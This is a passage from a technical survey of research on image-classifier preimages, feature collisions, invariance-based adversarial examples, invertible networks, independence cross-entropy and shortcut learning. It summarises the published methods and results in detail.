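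Their prior penalises extreme pixel values and, through a term called total variation, differences between neighbouring pixels. Without a prior, nothing in the objective favours a photograph over a noisy image with the same activations. The prior steers the search towards smoother images, but it also makes the activations match less closely. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the remaining error as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. When they made the smoothness penalty 100 times stronger, the error rose from 5.3% to 8.5% at the logits and from 10.0% to 40.8% at the first layer. With the settings they chose for each layer, the error ranged from 8.5% to about 26%.

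The result is therefore an approximate collision. It does not prove that an exact one exists, because injective networks such as i-RevNet can also produce near matches.

The starting point also affects which image the search finds. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, ran a search of this kind on 16 images and a ResNet18 classifier, with three random starts per image and 2,000 steps per start. Shu measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The activations of the images found had a similarity of 0.958 to the target's, but their pixels had a similarity of only 0.035 to the original image and 0.101 between different starts. Shu proposes a different method that also uses the original image's pass through the network. It gives pictures much closer to the original (0.939),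 but it is meant to show what a feature responds to in that image, not to find other members of the preimage.

### Matching one photograph while looking like another

A search can also start from a second photograph and stay close to it. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, call the starting photograph the source and the one whose activations they want to match the guide. They solve

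$$\min_x \|F_l(x) - F_l(x_{\text{guide}})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_j - x_{\text{source},j}| \le \delta \text{ for every pixel value } j.$$

With $\delta = 10$ on a scale of 0 to 255, the changes are barely visible. Sabour and colleagues call the resulting images feature adversaries. They tested 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs on the classifier Caffenet, matching the activations of its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units. The network assigned 95 of the altered images to the guide's class and none to the source's.

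Feature adversaries show both kinds of error about which differences matter. A feature adversary differs from its source image by a tiny change that can alter the network's prediction. It also has nearly the same activations as its guide image, even though the two images show different things.

The altered image's activations match the guide's more closely when larger changes to the image are allowed. The following table gives the average distance between these two sets of activations, as a fraction of the distance between the source's activations and the guide's.

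| Weights of the network | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Random, orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Random, ordinary | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Networks with random weights gave similar results, so the effect does not require training. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. One possible cause is the reduction from 154,587 input values to 4,096 units, but a layer's size does not predict how well a search can match its activations. With $\delta = 10$, the fraction was 0.66 both at an early layer with 186,624 values and at the next layer tested, which has 43,264. The method failed on some handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the researchers allowed changes large enough to reveal traces of the guide.

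### Finding several corners of a polytope

Each of these searches returns one image at a time. In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (2019), Li, Zhang and Malik instead searched for whole polytopes of inputs that share a target's activations at a ReLU layer. They turned the layer's equations and inequalities into an objective.

Let $z_j(x)$ be the pre-activation of unit $j$ for the image $x$, and let $y^*$ be the target's activations. Let $P$ be the set of units that are active for the target and $Q$ the set of inactive ones. Li and colleagues pick one unit $i$ from $Q$ and minimise

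$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \sum_{j \in P} \big(z_j(x) - y^*_j\big)^2 + \beta \Big( z_i(x) + \sum_{j \in Q,\, j \ne i} |z_j(x)| \Big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first sum keeps the active units at their target values. The term $z_i(x)$ pushes the chosen unit as far below zero as possible, which does not affect its activation. The last sum keeps the other inactive units near zero, the boundary at which they would become active. A corner, or vertex, of a polytope is a point where several such boundaries meet, so each choice of $i$ leads towards a different vertex.

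For example, in the earlier layer with three units, the preimage of the activations (2, 0, 0) is the segment from (2, −2) to (2, 0). Lowering the second unit's pre-activation moves the search towards (2, −2), and lowering the third's moves it towards (2, 0). The search may stop slightly off the segment, because a reduction in another term of the objective can outweigh a small error in the active unit.

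If the vertices are exact and the layer acts directly on the pixels, every blend of the vertices has the same activations. Li and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They matched the activations of a target image, a 7, at the first hidden layer. They found five vertices by starting from the 7 and five by starting from a different image, and sampled 2,000 random blends from each group. The network labelled all the blends as 7 with a confidence of 1.0, although those from the second group clearly did not look like 7s.

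They repeated the experiment on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, at its first fully connected layer. The network again assigned all 2,000 blends from each polytope to the target's class, with average confidences between 0.963 and 0.996. The average distance between vertices was 12 to 24% of the average distance between two ImageNet images, compared with about 13% in the MNIST experiment.

These distances overstate how different the vertices look, because most of the differences are fine patterns that people hardly notice. The difference between the target and the vertices that started from another image is more striking. To produce vertices that also differed visibly from one another, Li and colleagues restricted the search to images assembled from patches of real photographs. They collected 37 million patches of 32 × 32 pixels, found the ones most similar to each part of a starting image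 of a church, and optimised how to blend them.

| Target | Confidence for the target itself | Average confidence for blends | Distance between vertices, relative to ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same church | 0.952 | 0.877 | 23% |
| A cleaver | 0.999 | 0.800 | 26% |

All the blends again received the target's class, so the collisions do not depend entirely on fine noise. But the confidence was lower, which shows that the logits no longer matched closely.

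### How much of this ReLU explains

Li and colleagues attribute the polytopes to ReLU and conclude that they come from the architecture, not the weights, so training on different data could not remove them in general. For the MNIST network, ReLU is only part of the cause. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 units, so even without a nonlinearity, the input can change in at least 528 independent directions without changing the layer's output. Without pixel limits, the preimage therefore contains whole lines and has no vertices. The five images are better understood as points in or near the preimage than as its vertices, and their blends span at most four of its dimensions.

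The same applies to VGG-16, where the matched layer reduces 25,088 values to 4,096. Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the layer has fewer active units than inputs. Whether a wider layer meets this condition depends on its weights and biases, and therefore on training.

For a deeper layer, their theorem also describes a polytope in the space of the previous layer's activations, not in the space of images. The polytope may contain points that no image can produce, just as most of the segment in the three-unit example cannot be reached when another ReLU layer comes first. Li and colleagues avoid such points by searching over images directly. However, the theorem does not guarantee that blending two images blends their activations in VGG-16's earlier layers, so their results for blended images are only experimental evidence.

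They also suggest why earlier searches often found recognisable pictures, but the prior and the starting point explain the images' appearance better. In their account, if the objective contains only the difference between activations, its gradient vanishes as soon as the image enters the polytope, so the search stops near the edge, where images might happen to resemble the target. But Mahendran and Vedaldi also minimised that difference, and with a weak prior their images hardly looked like photographs. Feature adversaries still look like their source image, which is where the search starts.

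### Moving towards another image at constant confidence

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes level set traversal, where a level set contains all inputs with the same softmax probability for one chosen class. The method constrains only the model's confidence in that class, so it can move much further from the starting image. For example, it can start from an image of a goose and move towards an image of a dog while the model still classifies the input as a goose with high confidence.

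The gradient of that probability points in the direction in which it rises fastest. To a first approximation, moving at right angles to the gradient leaves the probability unchanged. Let $x$ be the current image, $x_t$ the target image and $g$ the gradient of the classification loss for the source's class, which lies along the same line. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the direction to the target, $\Delta = x_t - x$, and remove the part that lies along the gradient, which leaves $\Delta - \frac{g \cdot \Delta}{\|g\|^2}\, g$.
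2. Move 1% of the way in the remaining direction.
3. Add a small change that raises the confidence, at most 0.002 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 1. This corrects for the curvature of the level set.

The algorithm runs for up to 400 iterations and stops early if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value. If it didn't remove the gradient direction from each step, 400 steps that each covered 1% of the remaining distance would leave about 2% of the original distance. Removing one direction out of 150,528 usually changes a step very little, so the image can still get very close to the target.

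Balasubramanian and colleagues tested about 1,000 ImageNet images, with five targets each, on ResNet-50, DeiT-S (a small vision transformer), and adversarially trained versions of both. The table gives averages, with pixel values between 0 and 1. "Path" means the straight line from the source to the final image, and "triangle" the area between the source and two final images.

| Model | Typical pixel difference from target | Largest pixel difference | Confidence at source | Confidence on path | Confidence in triangle |
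|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image is almost identical to the target. The largest pixel difference is about 12 on a scale of 0 to 255, similar to the limit Sabour and colleagues used. On its own, the final image is much like an ordinary adversarial example, a picture of a dog changed slightly so that the model predicts "goose".

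Balasubramanian and colleagues also altered images with standard attacks and examined the straight line from each result to an unaltered image of the predicted class. The model was confident at both ends, but its confidence fell almost to zero in between. With level set traversal, by contrast, confidence stayed high along the whole path from the source. This happened for arbitrary targets, so they describe the high-confidence region as star-like, with straight limbs from the source towards images of many other classes. The limbs end abruptly, with confidence dropping quickly even slightly beyond the final image. For the ordinary ResNet-50, confidence was much lower in the triangles, so the area between two limbs often lies outside the region.

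The method does not hold all the logits fixed. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1) give the first class the same probability, even though the other two values are swapped. A level set for one class can therefore contain the preimages of many different logit vectors. In practice, the algorithm also lets the confidence vary, so its paths show how far a region of high confidence for one class extends, but they do not establish collisions at any layer.

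*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for changing an input while holding every output fixed. The algorithm computes the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. The eigenvectors of $J^\top J$ with eigenvalue zero are the directions in which no output changes to first order. The algorithm takes a short step along one of these directions, chosen at random, and then recomputes $J$. The steps have to be small because the directions change from point to point, so a step that is too long moves the outputs away from their original values. The amount of computation also grows with the cube of the number of inputs. For a 224 × 224 colour image, $J^\top J$ would have about 23 billion entries, whereas level set traversal needs only one gradient per step.

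### Generating inputs for a chosen output

Work in 2026 has extended these searches in two directions. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, start from a desired set of class probabilities and do not need a reference image. Their first method begins with a random image and uses the Jacobian to solve for an input with the desired output, in up to 30 iterations. Their second method works backwards through fully connected layers:

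1. Take logarithms of the probabilities to obtain logits, up to a constant that softmax ignores.
2. Undo the activation function, which has to be invertible.
3. Use the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix to find one input to the layer that gives the required pre-activations.
4. Add a random vector from the matrix's nullspace, which leaves the pre-activations unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier layer, then run the finished image through the network to check the result.

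They tested the first method on two vision transformers and the second on networks with one, two and six layers, all trained on MNIST. For every image they present, the network assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to the chosen digit and at most 0.1 to each other digit. The images for the one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, but those for the deeper networks and the transformers looked like random noise. The most accurate model classified 99.8% of its validation images correctly, so high accuracy on real digits does not prevent confident predictions on noise.

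As Pattichis and colleagues describe it, the backward method cannot generate all inputs with the desired output, although they state that it can. It fixes the constant in the first step, so it misses inputs whose logits are all higher or lower by the same amount. It can also fail partway, because SELU, the activation function in their experiments, never outputs less than about −1.76, and a random nullspace vector can produce activations below that, which no earlier layer could have supplied. The method does not yet cover ReLU, for which they plan to use linear programming, as Behrmann and colleagues did for a single layer.

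The other approach is to train a second network to produce the images. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) study devices that send a network's activations to a server instead of the photograph. A second network trained only to minimise the squared error in the pixels learns roughly the average of all images with the given activations, which is blurry wherever those images differ. Perera and colleagues instead predict both an average and the likely variation around it, draw a random starting point from that distribution, and use an image generator to turn it into a detailed picture. Each draw gives a different picture for the same activations. The generator is a much stronger image prior than a smoothness penalty because it has already learned from a large collection of images.

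They trained the system on 68,410 pairs of images and activations for each of five vision models, then ran the generated pictures through those models. The cosine distance to the original activations, which is 0 for a perfect match in direction, was 0.041 for DINOv3, 0.052 for ConvNeXt, 0.113 for PE, 0.282 for SigLIP 2 and 0.591 for Swin. The simple approach, which produces a blurry average, gave 0.208 for ConvNeXt, a worse match than the detailed pictures. The pictures for Swin looked about as close to the originals as those for the other models, even though their activations matched far less well, so a convincing reconstruction can lie well outside the layer preimage.

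## Changing an image's content while its logits stay fixed

The searches described so far find images whose logits match only approximately. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge matched logits exactly by using an image classifier that can be run backwards. They took the logits from one image and everything else the network had computed from another, then solved for the input that produces both. They attributed the results partly to the usual training loss and proposed a different one.

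### Two kinds of adversarial example

Let $x$ be a reference input and $x^*$ an altered one. As before, $D$ gives the model's predicted class. The oracle $o$ gives the true label, usually by human judgement.

- $x^*$ is a *perturbation-based* adversarial example if $\|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$ and $o(x^*) = o(x)$, but $D(x^*) \ne D(x)$.
- $x^*$ is an *invariance-based* adversarial example if $o(x^*) \ne o(x)$, but $D(x^*) = D(x)$.

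Both definitions depend on the reference input, so a single image can meet both. Suppose inputs are numbers, the true class is A below 0 and B above it, and a model's decision boundary is at 1. The model wrongly assigns 0.95 to class A. Compared with 1.05, which the model correctly assigns to B, 0.95 is a perturbation-based example because a change of 0.1 flipped the prediction without changing the true label. Compared with −2, a correctly classified A, it is an invariance-based example because the true label changed but the prediction did not. The input 0.1 is also misclassified, but with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it is only an invariance-based example, since the model doesn't assign any input within that distance to B.

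Under these definitions, every misclassified input is an invariance-based example relative to any correctly classified member of the class the model predicts, so the argmax version is rather easy to satisfy. A stricter version also requires the logits to agree, $F(x^*) = F(x)$, which an ordinary classification error does not guarantee. The experiments below use the stricter version. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) later applied the same pair of definitions to models trained to resist small changes.

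### A classifier with an exact inverse

i-RevNet, the earlier design by Jacobsen and colleagues, is invertible only up to its final averaging and projection onto the classes. The new network, called a fully invertible RevNet, has no such projection. It maps an input with $d$ values to an output with $d$ values, and the first $C$ of these are the logits for the $C$ classes:

$$F(x) = (z_s, z_n), \qquad z_s \in \mathbb{R}^C, \quad z_n \in \mathbb{R}^{d-C}.$$

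The remaining values, $z_n$, are the *nuisance variables*, which do not affect the prediction. There are 774 of them for a 784-pixel digit and ten classes, and 149,528 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph and a thousand classes.

The inverse is available because of how the layers are built. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, describe the two usual building blocks. Each splits its input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and leaves $x_1$ unchanged. An *additive* block replaces $x_2$ with

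$$y_2 = x_2 + t(x_1),$$

where $t$ can be any function, including a ReLU network that merges inputs. To recover $x_2$, one computes $t(x_1)$ again and subtracts it. Nobody ever has to invert $t$. An *affine* block also multiplies $x_2$ by non-zero factors that depend on $x_1$, which division can undo. Later blocks split the values differently, so that every value eventually changes.

With an inverse, the logit preimage is no longer hard to describe. It is

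$$\{F^{-1}(z_s, z_n) : z_n \in \mathbb{R}^{d-C}\},$$

so every choice of nuisance variables gives exactly one member, and no member is missing. An ordinary ReLU network would require the enumeration of flat pieces described earlier.

The inverse is exact in theory, but rounding errors can make it fail. Behrmann, Vicol and co-authors trained invertible classifiers on CIFAR-10. The classifier with additive blocks reached 89.7% accuracy and remained invertible. The one with affine blocks reached 89.1%, but its smallest singular value fell to about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ and its reconstructions overflowed to infinity. Adding a small penalty during training fixed this with no loss of accuracy. They also tested an invertible image generator on unfamiliar inputs. Inversion worked for all the ordinary CIFAR-10 images but failed for every image of pure noise and for 37% of photographs of textures. A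 combination of logits and nuisance variables from two images may also be unlike anything the network has seen, so inverting it could fail too. Running the finished image forwards again and comparing the logits would detect this.

Making the whole network invertible reduced its accuracy somewhat. The fully invertible RevNet had a top-1 error of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 24.7% for both an ordinary ResNet-50 and the largest i-RevNet. It was still a competent classifier, so we can't dismiss its failures as the result of bad training.

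### Metameric sampling

*Metameric sampling* takes three steps:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits, $z_s$.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its nuisance variables, $\tilde z_n$.
3. Compute $x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$.

The result is a metamer of A. It has A's logits by construction, and the procedure needs no gradient search. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and computes the logit $z_s = x_2 + x_1^2$ and the nuisance variable $z_n = x_1$. If A is (1, 2), its logit is 3 and its nuisance variable is 1. If B is (3, −4), its logit is 5 and its nuisance variable is 3. The metamer combines A's logit with B's nuisance variable, so $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 3 - 9 = -6$.

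In a good classifier, the nuisance variables would contain only information irrelevant to the class. Combining the logits of a 3 with the nuisance variables of a 6 would then give a 3 in the handwriting of the 6. If the result is a 6, the network's logits do not capture the difference between the two digits.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and co-authors first tried this on an artificial task, in which a network had to classify points as lying on one of two 100-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 10. The network classified the points perfectly. But within the plane through a point and one of its metamers, they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained afterwards on the nuisance variables alone, did change its prediction when a point in that plane moved between the spheres. So the network had kept the information needed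 to tell the spheres apart but had left it out of the logits.

A classifier can have this fault and still score perfectly, because it can ignore many coordinates and be right about typical points. For example, a classifier might add up the squares of only 50 of the 100 coordinates. For random points, the sum will be near 0.5 on the inner sphere and near 50 on the outer one, so a threshold of 5 will practically never fail. Yet an inner point can move to the outer sphere by growing only in the other 50 coordinates, which leaves the sum unchanged. More random training points would hardly help, since random outer points almost never have nearly all their squared length in the 50 ignored coordinates.

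On MNIST and ImageNet, the metamers looked like the image that supplied the nuisance variables. A picture of almost any digit could have the same logits as a picture of any other digit, and photographs of quite different things could share all 1,000 ImageNet logits. A large preimage does not by itself imply this, because all of its members could in principle show the same object.

The ImageNet evidence consists of example images, with no measured success rate. The metamers are not a random sample of real images, since they would follow that distribution only if the logits and nuisance variables were statistically independent. A metamer can also be very close to the image that supplied its nuisance variables. It is then a perturbation-based example relative to that image and an invariance-based example relative to the image that supplied its logits, like 0.95 on the number line.

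The researchers tested whether the fault is peculiar to invertible networks, which have to store every detail of the image somewhere, by attacking an ordinary ResNet-152. They used a gradient search to adjust one image until its logits were close to another's, and again obtained images whose content did not match their logits. The two sets of logits matched only approximately, but the result makes an explanation based only on invertibility unlikely. The paths of constant confidence that Balasubramanian and colleagues found in ordinary networks and vision transformers also count against that explanation, although those paths hold only one class's probability fixed.

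Both kinds of failure can also be produced from a single photograph. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) took 12 output units of a ResNet-50 trained for robustness and, for each unit, 10 photographs of the class it encodes. For every photograph, a gradient-free search produced one image that was far from the photograph but gave the unit the same activation, and another that was close to it but silenced the unit. The far images are invariances in the plain sense, but perhaps only some are adversarial, because the other logits were free to change and a large change to a picture need not alter what it shows.

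### Why cross-entropy leaves features unused

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for each training image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. If one feature is enough to identify the class of every training image, a network that uses only this feature can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its logits. Using a second feature that carries the same information would barely reduce the loss. Cross-entropy therefore trains the logits to predict the label, but not to reflect everything in the image that bears on the label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* gives this explanation for why an image's content can change while its logits stay fixed.

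A new classifier trained only on the MNIST network's nuisance variables identified the digits better than the logits did, so the logits certainly did not contain all of the network's information about the class.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, later described many failures of deep learning as symptoms of this one problem, in which a model learns a feature that works on the available data and fails elsewhere. Indifference between features may be only part of the cause, because in some settings training actively favours the shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions. One feature always agreed with the label and a shortcut agreed in only 90% of cases, yet the model still relied on the shortcut. It fitted the roughly 100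 examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label by memorising their noise, which is feasible in 300 dimensions, and it did worse on new examples of that kind. The final training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so the optimiser had not got stuck. The paper attributes the preference to the type of solution that gradient descent on cross-entropy loss approaches, the *max-margin* classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training points.

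### Independence cross-entropy

An invertible network loses no information, so $x$ and $(z_s, z_n)$ tell one equally much about the label $y$. The chain rule for mutual information then splits the total in two ways:

$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s \mid z_n).$$

The term $I(y; z_n \mid z_s)$ is the information about $y$ that the nuisance variables add once the logits are known. Ordinary training increases only $I(y; z_s)$. Training could also reduce $I(y; z_n)$, which appears in the second way of splitting the total. Because the data fix the total, this reduction must increase $I(y; z_s \mid z_n)$, the information that only the logits can supply.

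In a simplified example, each image consists of two bits, a shortcut $a$ and the digit's shape $b$, and both equal the label in the training data. If the network sets the logit $z_s = a$ and $z_n = b$, it meets the cross-entropy objective because $z_s$ carries the full bit of information about the label. But $z_n$ carries the same bit, so $I(y; z_n) = 1$ and $I(y; z_s \mid z_n) = 0$. A penalty on $I(y; z_n)$ rules this solution out.

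Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so the new loss estimates it with a second network, the *nuisance classifier* $q_\phi$, which tries to predict the label from $z_n$. The *independence cross-entropy* is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\big],$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of the invertible network and $p_\theta$ is the softmax of its logits. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. In the second, the nuisance classifier adjusts $\phi$ to predict the label as well as it can, while the main network adjusts $\theta$ to make it fail.

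The link to mutual information is the inequality

$$I(y; z_n) \ge H(y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\big],$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything. The better the nuisance classifier, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. This is a lower bound, though, and the main network minimises it. If the nuisance classifier is too weak, its failure does not show that the label information has gone; it may just have become harder to read. In practice Jacobsen, Behrmann and co-authors added a third term, which fits simple Gaussian distributions to the nuisance variables and encourages them to be independent of the logits.

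They checked the outcome by metameric sampling, holding a digit's logits fixed while moving gradually from its nuisance variables to those of another image. The digit turned into a different digit in the network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but only its style changed in the network trained with the new loss. A fresh classifier trained on the second network's nuisance variables also did poorly, while the error of the logits on ordinary test digits stayed about the same.

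### What the theorem on distribution shift establishes

The case for the loss also rests on a theorem, numbered 6 in the study. It concerns test data that differ from the training data, for instance because a shortcut has disappeared. Write $I_T$ for mutual information under the training distribution and $I_S$ for the same quantity under the shifted one. The theorem supposes that training succeeded completely, so $I_T(y; z_n) = 0$, and makes two assumptions about the shift:

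$$I_S(y; z_n) \le I_T(y; z_n), \qquad I_S(y; z_s \mid z_n) \le I_S(y; z_s).$$

In words, the nuisance variables do not become more informative about the label, and knowing them does not make the logits more informative. The first assumption gives $I_S(y; z_n) = 0$. Substituting this into the chain rule gives

$$I_S(y; x) = I_S(y; z_s \mid z_n) \le I_S(y; z_s) \le I_S(y; x).$$

The last step holds because the logits are computed from the input. The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal, and $I_S(y; z_s) = I_S(y; x)$. After the shift, the logits contain all the information about the label that the input still contains.

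The logits may still be less informative than they were in training. If every test image were black, for example, the theorem would hold with zero on both sides. Ruling this out also requires $I_S(y; x) = I_T(y; x)$, meaning that the shift removes no information about the label overall, and neither assumption guarantees this. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023) state this condition explicitly in a lemma in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*. It is reasonable when the shift removes a shortcut from a picture of a digit, since the digit is still legible. Even then, informative logits can give wrong predictions. If a shift swapped the logits of all 1s and 7s, the mutual information would not change, but every prediction for those digits would be wrong.

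The two assumptions carry more weight than they seem to, because they concern what the network has learned as well as how the data change. Return to the two bits, and let $a \oplus b$ be 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Two invertible networks now satisfy the loss perfectly:

| Logit | Nuisance variable | On the training data | After the shortcut becomes random |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | $a \oplus b$ | logit = label, nuisance = 0 | logit = label |
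| $a$ | $a \oplus b$ | logit = label, nuisance = 0 | logit is random |

On the training data, where $a$ and $b$ always agree, the network that uses the digit and the one that uses the shortcut have identical outputs, so any loss computed from those outputs is the same for both. Only the theorem's second assumption excludes the shortcut network, because after the shift its logit is useless alone but reveals the label when combined with the nuisance variable. If the shortcut is always 0 at test time instead of random, the nuisance variable equals the label, which breaks the first assumption.

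The same network is a counterexample to the lemma as Jeong and colleagues state it. They require the nuisance variable to be independent of the label and independent of the main representation. Both conditions hold here when the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but they do not imply that the nuisance variable is independent of the label and the representation jointly, which the proof needs. Theorem 6 includes the assumption about combinations that their lemma lacks, but it omits the lemma's condition on total information.

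So the loss removes the most obvious way of relying on a shortcut, but experiments are needed to check whether a trained network then finds the digit.

### Removing a shortcut at test time

For that experiment the researchers made *shiftMNIST*, two altered versions of MNIST with a planted shortcut. In the binary version, each training image has an extra pixel whose position identifies the digit, and the test images lack this pixel. In the textured version, each digit has its own background texture type during training, but textures are assigned at random at test time. The table gives the error rates on the shifted test images.

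| Network and loss | Binary version | Textured version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Fully invertible, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Fully invertible, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy made no errors on their training images, but removing a single pixel made the ResNet misclassify nearly three quarters of the test digits. For comparison, Jeong and colleagues report an error of 0.45% for a small convolutional network trained and tested on ordinary MNIST.

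Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the loss. Switching from the ResNet to the invertible network under the same loss lowered the error by 16.7 percentage points on the binary version and 14.1 on the textured one. The new loss lowered it by another 22.4 and 13.7 points. Roughly half of the improvement from the top row to the bottom row therefore comes from the architecture. The new loss also includes the Gaussian term, so the remaining gain may not come from the nuisance classifier alone.

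An error of 35% after the loss of one pixel is still very high. It is less clear what accuracy to expect on the textured version. Shen, Li and Liu (2019), in *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow*, point out that the training labels fit the textures as well as the digits, so a network cannot learn from the data which of them the test will use. They put the best accuracy to expect at around 50%. If a random texture matches its digit a tenth of the time and the network classifies by the digit in half of the other cases, the figure is 55%. Against that standard, the invertible network's 40% accuracy looks considerably better than its raw error rate suggests.

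### Later tests and related losses

Shen and colleagues used the textured version to test a different remedy. They kept an ordinary convolutional network and added a term that maximises the mutual information between neighbouring layers, so that less information is lost before the output. Without this term, the network recognised 12.4% of the shifted digits, close to the ResNet's result. Adding it raised accuracy to 54.5%, above the 40.0% they quote for independence cross-entropy.

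The comparison favours their method because they chose the training checkpoint that best recognised digits in validation images with random textures, the same kind of shift used in the test. The checkpoint they chose for recognising textures got only 31.8% of the digits right. Still, their result suggests that recovering the neglected feature does not require an invertible architecture, at least on images this small.

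The closest test on larger images is by Jeong and colleagues, who describe the earlier invertible approach as limited to the scale of MNIST. They replaced the invertible network with an autoencoder, whose decoder has to reconstruct the image from the main representation and the nuisance variables together. They also trained the encoder to push the nuisance classifier's predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes instead of making them as wrong as possible, because they expected the original form to be potentially unstable. This version is also preferable because the predictions of a reliably wrong classifier still contain information about the label.

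A small vision transformer trained this way on ImageNet had 25.1% error on ordinary test images, the same as one trained with cross-entropy. Its error was lower on artistic renditions (67.1% versus 70.3%) and on sketches (77.7% versus 80.3%). On images of objects placed in front of backgrounds from random other classes, its accuracy was 80.5% versus 77.8%, so it relied a little less on the background. These gains are much smaller than those on shiftMNIST, as expected, since natural photographs rarely contain a shortcut that is perfect in training and useless at test time.

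Most of the benefit also seems to come from other parts of the method. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, removing the nuisance loss raised the error on corrupted images from 23.3% to 24.1%, while removing the reconstruction loss raised it to 29.2%. On clean images, removing the nuisance loss raised the error from 7.1% to 8.0%. Jeong and colleagues did not repeat the metameric test, so their results do not show whether an image's content could still be replaced without changing its logits.

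Other work kept the invertible network but changed the loss. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) used an objective with no nuisance classifier and reached almost the accuracy of standard classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Planted pixels are also still used as a test case. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) adds a coloured pixel that reveals whether a digit is below 5, trains with ordinary cross-entropy, and removes the pixel at test time to study how a network's training foreshadows its later failure. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of independence cross-entropy itself on anything larger than MNIST.

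## The trade-off between robustness to small changes and excess invariance

A common defence against perturbation-based adversarial examples is to train a model to keep its prediction constant within a small ball around each training image. If the ball also contains images with a different true label, the model learns to get those images wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that this happens on MNIST, even in a network that has been mathematically proven to be robust.

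### Invariance-based examples of bounded size

The original definition of an invariance-based example puts no limit on how much the input changes, so at the level of the predicted class any ordinary misclassified image counts. Tramèr and colleagues object that this makes an attack trivial, and therefore require the altered input to stay close to the original. For a correctly classified input $x$, an ε-bounded invariance-based adversarial example is an input $x^*$ with

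$$D(x^*) = D(x), \qquad o(x^*) \ne o(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The oracle must also assign $x^*$ to a real class, which rules out images that people cannot recognise as anything.

The size of a change, $\|x^* - x\|$, depends on the choice of norm. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the pixels that change, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. On MNIST, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 30% of the full range.

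Work on perturbation-based examples uses the same kind of limit and usually assumes that no change within it alters the true label, because asking people to label every altered image would be too expensive.

### Why a fixed radius forces errors

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true label. If a model classifies $x$ correctly and its prediction is constant on a ball around $x$ of radius greater than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it must misclassify some input in the ball. A smaller radius avoids this error, but the model may then misclassify $x$ after larger changes that don't alter its true label.

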